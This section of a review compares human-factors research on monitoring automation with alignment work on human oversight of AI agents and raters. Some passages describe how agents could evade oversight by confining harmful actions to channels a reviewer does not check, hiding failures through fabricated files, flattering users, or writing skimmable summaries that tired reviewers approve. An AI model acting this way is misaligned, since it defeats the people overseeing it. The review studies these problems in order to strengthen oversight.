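They also tested two kinds of assistance. One gave raters three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into parts, and the AI filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. This often left the rater little to do, and on one set of questions the AI filled in 96% of the parts.

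| | No help | Three possible answers | Task in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all tasks | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | About 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong and one of the other two was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of tasks and 16% on another. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But the drop in corrections is large, and Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern when their raters could read the AI's verdict.

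### Comparison with the monitoring studies

The aid in the simulated flights also helped students when it was right and misled them when it was wrong, and they followed most of its false instructions. Warnings seem to work as poorly now as they did then. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading, but many still relied on it too much. Practice made the raters better at fact-checking, but it did not stop the AI's full output from making them worse.

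The decline among Anthropic's testers resembles the drop in detection that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured after about 20 minutes with automation of constant reliability. Their participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do, so testers who only had to review commands might also have caught more. Most experiments on judging answers cannot test for such a decline, because the AI in them was wrong at least a quarter of the time. Someone who audits a deployed system may see hundreds of harmless actions for each harmful one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists sustaining attention when harmful actions are rare as an open problem.

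Other questions are new. Students on the simulated flights could settle any doubt by looking at a gauge that was always accurate, but people who judge a model's answer often have nothing comparable. Verbatim quotations from websites may have helped Jain's raters because the quotations were the closest thing to such a gauge. Debate is meant to work without one, by making two unreliable speakers check each other. The old experiments had no need for such a method, and their results don't show whether it will work.

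Jain and colleagues divided the work according to the machine's confidence rather than the operator's state, which adaptive automation researchers had wanted to use. The oversight therefore depends partly on how reliable the machine's confidence is.

The flight aid also failed in the same 12 ways whatever the students did. A model trained on its evaluators' approval can change which mistakes it makes, and may keep the ones they do not notice. Researchers cannot study this with planted errors, because those errors do not adapt to the person looking for them. They have to train a model on people's judgements and then test those people again, as Wen and colleagues did, but give the model enough information to learn the right answers.

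## What the research leaves out about language-model alignment

Few researchers have trained a model on people's judgements and then tested the same people on what it produces. Reviewers have pointed out other gaps, but disagree about who is responsible. Some say research on people and machines has little to offer on AI systems whose aims may be wrong. Others say alignment researchers have neglected people, or are rediscovering what researchers in neighbouring fields already knew.

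### Gaps that reviewers and panels have named

In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) found two gaps in research on teams of people and AI. The first is how to design agents that fit human values and objectives, which is hard partly because people struggle to state their goals. The second is that organisations underuse AI, because they treat it as a fixed tool and people hesitate to accept it as a teammate. Closing the second gap before the first would be risky, and some hesitation is reasonable if nobody can reliably give an agent the right objectives. Lou and colleagues warn that an AI may deceive its users or accommodate them too readily. But they define human–AI teaming as collaboration towards shared goals, which excludes the most worrying cases, where the AI doesn't share people's goals.

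In 2022, the National Academies set out a research agenda with objectives for the next one to five, six to ten and 11 to 15 years. It includes how trust changes when a team's goals change, how people could explain things to an AI system or tell it their goals, and how to test software for blind spots, rare cases and gradual drift. They also want systems that learn to be more transparent, because people cannot work well with a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Their discussion treats learning as something that makes a machine harder to follow, rather than as a way for it to pick up an overseer's mistakes.

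Gaube and colleagues say that older research dealt with similar problems, but that foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) and agents need new forms of oversight. They cite the agents' opacity and greater freedom of action, and changes in how well a model works over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three usual oversight arrangements, in which a person approves each decision, monitors and handles exceptions, or sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It notes that all three assume a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories and hands the result to a person. But an agent can act, for example by sending an email, before anyone has a result to accept or reject.

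*Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2020) considered how 15 categories of human factors method might help to design Prometheus, a fictional AI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. It concluded that every category could contribute, though some methods needed extending. This is weak evidence, because human factors researchers were judging their own field's methods on a machine that doesn't exist. A three-year project described in UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* aims to design and test actual controls, including regulation and monitoring systems.

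### The complaint that AI researchers ignore human factors

Haldar, a blogger who writes about building software with language models, complains that the AI community "has largely ignored this literature". Haldar considers "human in the loop" a cop-out because it doesn't specify what the person is approving, which could be the final result, the steps the agent took, its interpretation of the goal or the evidence it relied on.

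In *HCC Is All You Need*, Gilbert (2024) argues that alignment is a type of human-centred computing, a field that has spent over 40 years trying to fit technology to what people want. Gilbert concludes that alignment researchers should use that field's findings instead of reinventing them under new names. The argument is about a page long and partly a joke, since Gilbert restates it as an equation "to observe norms". It covers only what Gilbert considers the sensible kind of alignment and sets aside the tradition concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Much of the concern about systems that deliberately resist oversight comes from that tradition, so Gilbert's argument does not show that human-centred computing has dealt with that concern.

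Human factors researchers have made this complaint too. Salmon, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence*, collected the views of ten researchers, apparently the paper's own authors. They found little evidence that human factors was influencing programmes to develop AGI. Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence even if it existed, because companies publish little about how they design their products.

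Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers tell users to double-check an agent's work but supply almost none of the tools needed to do so. They also argue that developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as separate from the quality of the system.

Some recent alignment research does refer to the human-automation literature. Shi and colleagues cite Lee and See on trust, Parasuraman and Manzey on complacency, and Skitka on automation bias. Their study built on the Google DeepMind experiments by Jain and colleagues. Rishub Jain led both projects, so they are not independent signs of a wider change, but the UK's AI Security Institute has also included sustained attention as a topic in its research agenda.

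It is less clear that any of this affects products. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. It also reports no known research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. If there is none, alignment research also has a gap, in the area where human factors research on workload and attention would be most useful.

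### Aligning AI to people and people to AI

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that alignment research often treats alignment as static and one-way, a matter of making an AI system's objectives match people's. They say this neglects how people change as they use AI and how they find out what they want from it.

The researchers started with 34,213 papers, mostly published between January 2019 and January 2024 at leading conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. A keyword search reduced these to 2,136. They then kept the 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers build human values into AI or how people learn to evaluate it. Two people coded each paper, and their codes agreed 78% of the time.

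The resulting framework has two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" covers which values people want an AI to have, how they express them, and how developers build them in. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people learn to understand and criticise AI, and how individuals and society adapt to it. Shen and colleagues include teaching people to audit AI and to know when to doubt it, so the second name is unfortunate because it suggests that people should conform to the machine. Of the three meanings of "bidirectional" in research on robots, theirs is closest to mutual adaptation. In *Position*, a later version, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) call the second direction critical and underexplored.

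The review finds that alignment researchers rely heavily on explicit feedback, such as ratings and rankings, and much less on indirect signs, such as the options a user discards. It also finds that they evaluate models automatically more often than with people, and that most studies of people and AI working together assume the AI is an assistant less capable than its user.

The review by Shen and colleagues is stronger evidence that machine-learning research treats alignment as one-way than that research as a whole does, because many of the 411 papers reviewed are about how people understand and use AI. It is not evidence of what human factors research has left out, because Shen and colleagues searched no human factors journals and excluded autonomous vehicles and physical robots, which ruled out most research on cockpits, cars and robot teammates. Their abstract cites Wikipedia's article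 on AI alignment for the claim that alignment research is one-way, although the review itself is better evidence.

### Three goals and three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues' framework includes both kinds of research. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their three goals (handover, error detection and synergy) require different things of the overseer.

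A person can take over from a failing AI only if they know what is happening at that moment, and Uber's test operator did not. An overseer can catch and correct an error only if it is detectable, they can recognise it, and an available intervention would help. Synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, also requires the overseer to leave correct outputs unchanged.

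The framework also has three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer notices from many patients' results that the system has become less accurate, and retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer enforces regulations and contracts, if necessary by requiring the developer to retrain the system. People can share information across layers, so a radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can report it to someone who can fix the cause.

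Most experiments on monitoring automation belong to the real-time layer. People who rate a language model's answers during training work in the systemic layer, because their judgements change how the model behaves for everyone. But they usually see one case at a time, as the radiologist does, and may never see the pattern their ratings produce.

Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. The framework can therefore expose flaws in a plan, but this doesn't show that oversight planned this way prevents more harm. None of the four cases involved training a language model.

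### Feedback that changes the model

Human factors research explains well why a tired or overloaded reviewer approves too much. But in nearly all its experiments, the approval has no effect on how the machine behaves next time.

Mitchell and colleagues describe what could happen when it does. Suppose an agent can present the same flawed plan either in detail or as a short, confident summary. Alert reviewers reject half of the flawed plans in either form, while tired reviewers reject 40% of the detailed ones and only 20% of the summaries. If developers train the agent on these decisions, it earns more approval by writing summaries. Reviewers then see more summaries, miss more flaws and approve more plans, which reinforces the agent's tendency to summarize. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether somebody checked the work.

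They call this a potential loop, and their evidence is about its separate parts rather than the whole. Developers often train models on human feedback and evaluate agents by users' behaviour, and users prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Direct evidence that training on approval makes errors harder to notice is weaker than it first seemed, because the best-known experiment withheld information the model needed to answer correctly. The loop also depends on how much weight developers give to users' approval compared with automatic tests and expert ratings, and developers rarely disclose this.

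The older research arguably already contains ways to break the loop. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, and checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality before using them as a training signal. They also propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. That idea is new, but it relies on fatigue measures developed by human factors researchers. The field therefore has many of the methods needed to study this problem, but has mostly applied them to machines that do not learn from their overseers.

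### Situations that nobody tested

Bainbridge recognised in 1983 that operators are there partly to handle what designers failed to foresee. The National Academies recommend training people on disturbances, rare cases and new events, and testing AI systems for as long as the systems are in use.

An autothrottle can surprise a crew only by changing the thrust or failing to change it. A general-purpose agent can read files, send messages, spend money and write new programs, in any order. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions such an agent could take, because it is meant to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing long sequences thoroughly is also too expensive for most organisations that use agents. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people need to assess an agent's actions while it works.

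*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Developers could relax the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

Giving an agent more freedom as its record improves is practical, but a good record supports less freedom than it seems to. If an agent has deleted 1,000 files without a mistake, its error rate on similar deletions is probably below 0.3%, but that record is weak evidence of how it will handle its first payment. Under Lee and See's idea of specificity, trust earned on one function should not automatically extend to another. Relaxing approval after a long run of success also creates the conditions in which people monitor automation badly.

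The best answer from human factors is to choose intervention points by how serious the consequences could be. An organisation can make deletions recoverable or limit an agent's spending without predicting how the agent might go wrong. Gaube and colleagues add that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before use. Neither measure helps much with harmful actions that look harmless at the time, such as a subtle mistake in research that other people then rely on.

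### A judge who knows less than the system

This gap is easy to exaggerate, because Bainbridge described the problem over 40 years ago. She proposed a computer that works in ways people can follow. That is reasonable for a chemical plant, but it loses the advantage that makes a more capable AI worth using.

Scalable oversight researchers want human overseers to keep their advantage over AI systems, but they have defined the problem in different ways. Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight in training. The two definitions call for different solutions. If only human time is scarce, selecting cases better may be enough, but more time will not help a judge who cannot understand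 the work.

A judge who is less able than the machine can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that this principle is well established in safety engineering but largely absent from tests of AI agents. In its example, a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), so the assistant is worth having even though it spots fewer hazards than the researcher.

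The assumption that the misses are unrelated matters a great deal. In Shi and colleagues' study, groups of three people were wrong on 37.5% of items and the AI on 34.7%. If these errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items. They were both wrong on 22%, presumably because some items were hard for people and the AI alike.

Errors were more strongly correlated between two models (0.60, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical) than between people and a model (0.41). This is a reason to keep people involved even when they are no more accurate than a second AI. The assistance methods that Shi and colleagues tested weakened that advantage.

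Nobody knows how far this applies to systems much more capable than people, and Shi and colleagues say that their experiments do not settle the question. They suggest that the AI produce evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can check even if they could not have produced the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to expect difficulty when AI agents do alignment research. Training favours work that people approve, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same training may also repeat one another's errors, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Both problems can arise without any agent sabotaging the research.

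Human factors researchers described this problem early, but neither they nor scalable oversight researchers have solved it.

### Aims that the overseer does not share

Displaying a machine's plans and reasons, as in the SAT model, helps a person only if the machine reports them honestly. Most research on teams also assumes that teammates share a goal. Human factors researchers have considered hostile people, including those who attack an AI system or feed it false information, but they have done much less work on machines that act against their own overseers.

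Lou and colleagues raise the problem that a machine can have the wrong aims because nobody managed to explain the right ones. The two-way methods in human factors suit this problem well because a cooperative machine can ask questions and accept corrections. They may fail if the machine has settled on a different aim and gains by hiding it.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend borrowing from older research on software agents, which has long studied partners whose interests conflict. Some of its models of trust separate a partner's competence from its willingness to cooperate. An overseer who uses a single trust rating would confuse an honest but clumsy agent with a skilful one that conceals things. Other researchers design rules that make honest reporting an agent's best strategy, so that nobody has to detect lies afterwards. The rules are guaranteed to work only if the designers have correctly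 described what the agent wants, knows and can do, which is hard to establish for a language model.

An agent's aims matter even if the overseer is very good at recognising harm. Suppose an agent takes ten harmful actions and a reviewer checks a random fifth of everything it does. The chance of checking at least one of the ten is about 89%, because the chance of missing them all is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If the reviewer instead checks only payments and the agent knows this, the agent can confine its harmful actions to emails, and the chance falls to zero. Experiments in which researchers schedule the failures in advance cannot measure this kind of evasion.

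Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents hid failures from the people they worked for by, for example, fabricating files or citing unsupported results. An agent can behave this way without a lasting hidden aim, because training it to complete tasks may have taught it that apparent success is rewarded more than admitted failure. Whatever the cause, the overseer faces the same immediate problem of hidden failures.

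Several ordinary safeguards can expose both honest errors and concealment, including unpredictable audits, comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, and having someone other than the beneficiary approve the work. AI control researchers go further and design procedures that assume a model may be trying to defeat them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, developers are beginning to apply these procedures to running agents, but nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that they make a powerful, potentially misaligned AI safe to deploy. The procedures still need human factors research wherever a person has to read an alert and act on it.

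### Output that persuades or flatters

Human factors researchers know that a machine's manner affects how much people trust it, and have compared robots that make suggestions in different tones. In those experiments, a designer chose the robot's manner in advance. A language model, however, can tailor what it says to each person, and training can reward it for pleasing them.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which flattering models endorsed users' actions more often than other people would, and users preferred and trusted those models more. In another study, people favourably rated conversations in which their own beliefs or actions had moved further from reality. Even a model that says nothing false can mislead, since, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, an assistant can steer a decision by choosing which true facts to mention.

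In experiments on human–machine teams, researchers often ask participants how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy the machine seemed, and count higher ratings as a benefit. This is a weak measure of success because a flattering machine would score well. The theory of trust calibration avoids this mistake, but researchers can apply it only if they also record when the machine is right.

One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that approval is no longer the easier choice. Mitchell and colleagues list similar measures but acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, which gives a company competing for users a reason not to adopt these measures. The measures also suit separate decisions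 better than months of conversation, during which an assistant could gradually influence the judgement a person records first.

### Reasoning that people cannot see

Under the older theories of transparency, designers should show a machine's reasons. A conventional planning program contains explicit constraints and priorities, so the designer mainly has to decide which ones to display.

A language model generates its written reasoning as text, which can be incomplete, and a better display cannot show reasons the model never wrote down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

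Shen and colleagues suggest comparing a model's statements with its internal activity, much as a lie detector compares a person's answers with their pulse. Lie detectors are unreliable, so the comparison is not very encouraging. Shi and colleagues tried a related method with a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They trained classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer was correct, and used the prediction to choose between that answer and a person's. No version consistently did better than always using the answers of whichever was more accurate, the model or the person. The classifiers were trained to detect mistakes rather than dishonesty, so the result doesn't rule out Shen and colleagues' suggestion.

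A human factors researcher could reply that people supervise many things without seeing inside them. A manager cannot read an employee's mind but can inspect the accounts, ask for evidence and limit what the employee may sign. Overseers of agents can do the same with action logs and permissions. These methods work when the harm is visible in the agent's actions, but they give little warning of an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave, which is when seeing its reasoning would have helped most.

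### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union has written some of the older research into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The Act classes a system as high-risk according to its use, for example in hiring or education. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and stay alert to automation bias and over-reliance. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

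These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 covers real-time oversight much more directly than model training, and many coding agents and chatbots will fall outside the high-risk category. Alertness is also easier to require than to achieve, since even people who have just learned about automation bias continue to follow wrong advice. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely cover whether they realistically can. Gaube and colleagues expect compliance to be hard to test, because regulators would have to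 turn words such as "effective" into something measurable. A company could show an inspector a trained overseer and a working stop button without knowing what share of the system's errors that person catches.
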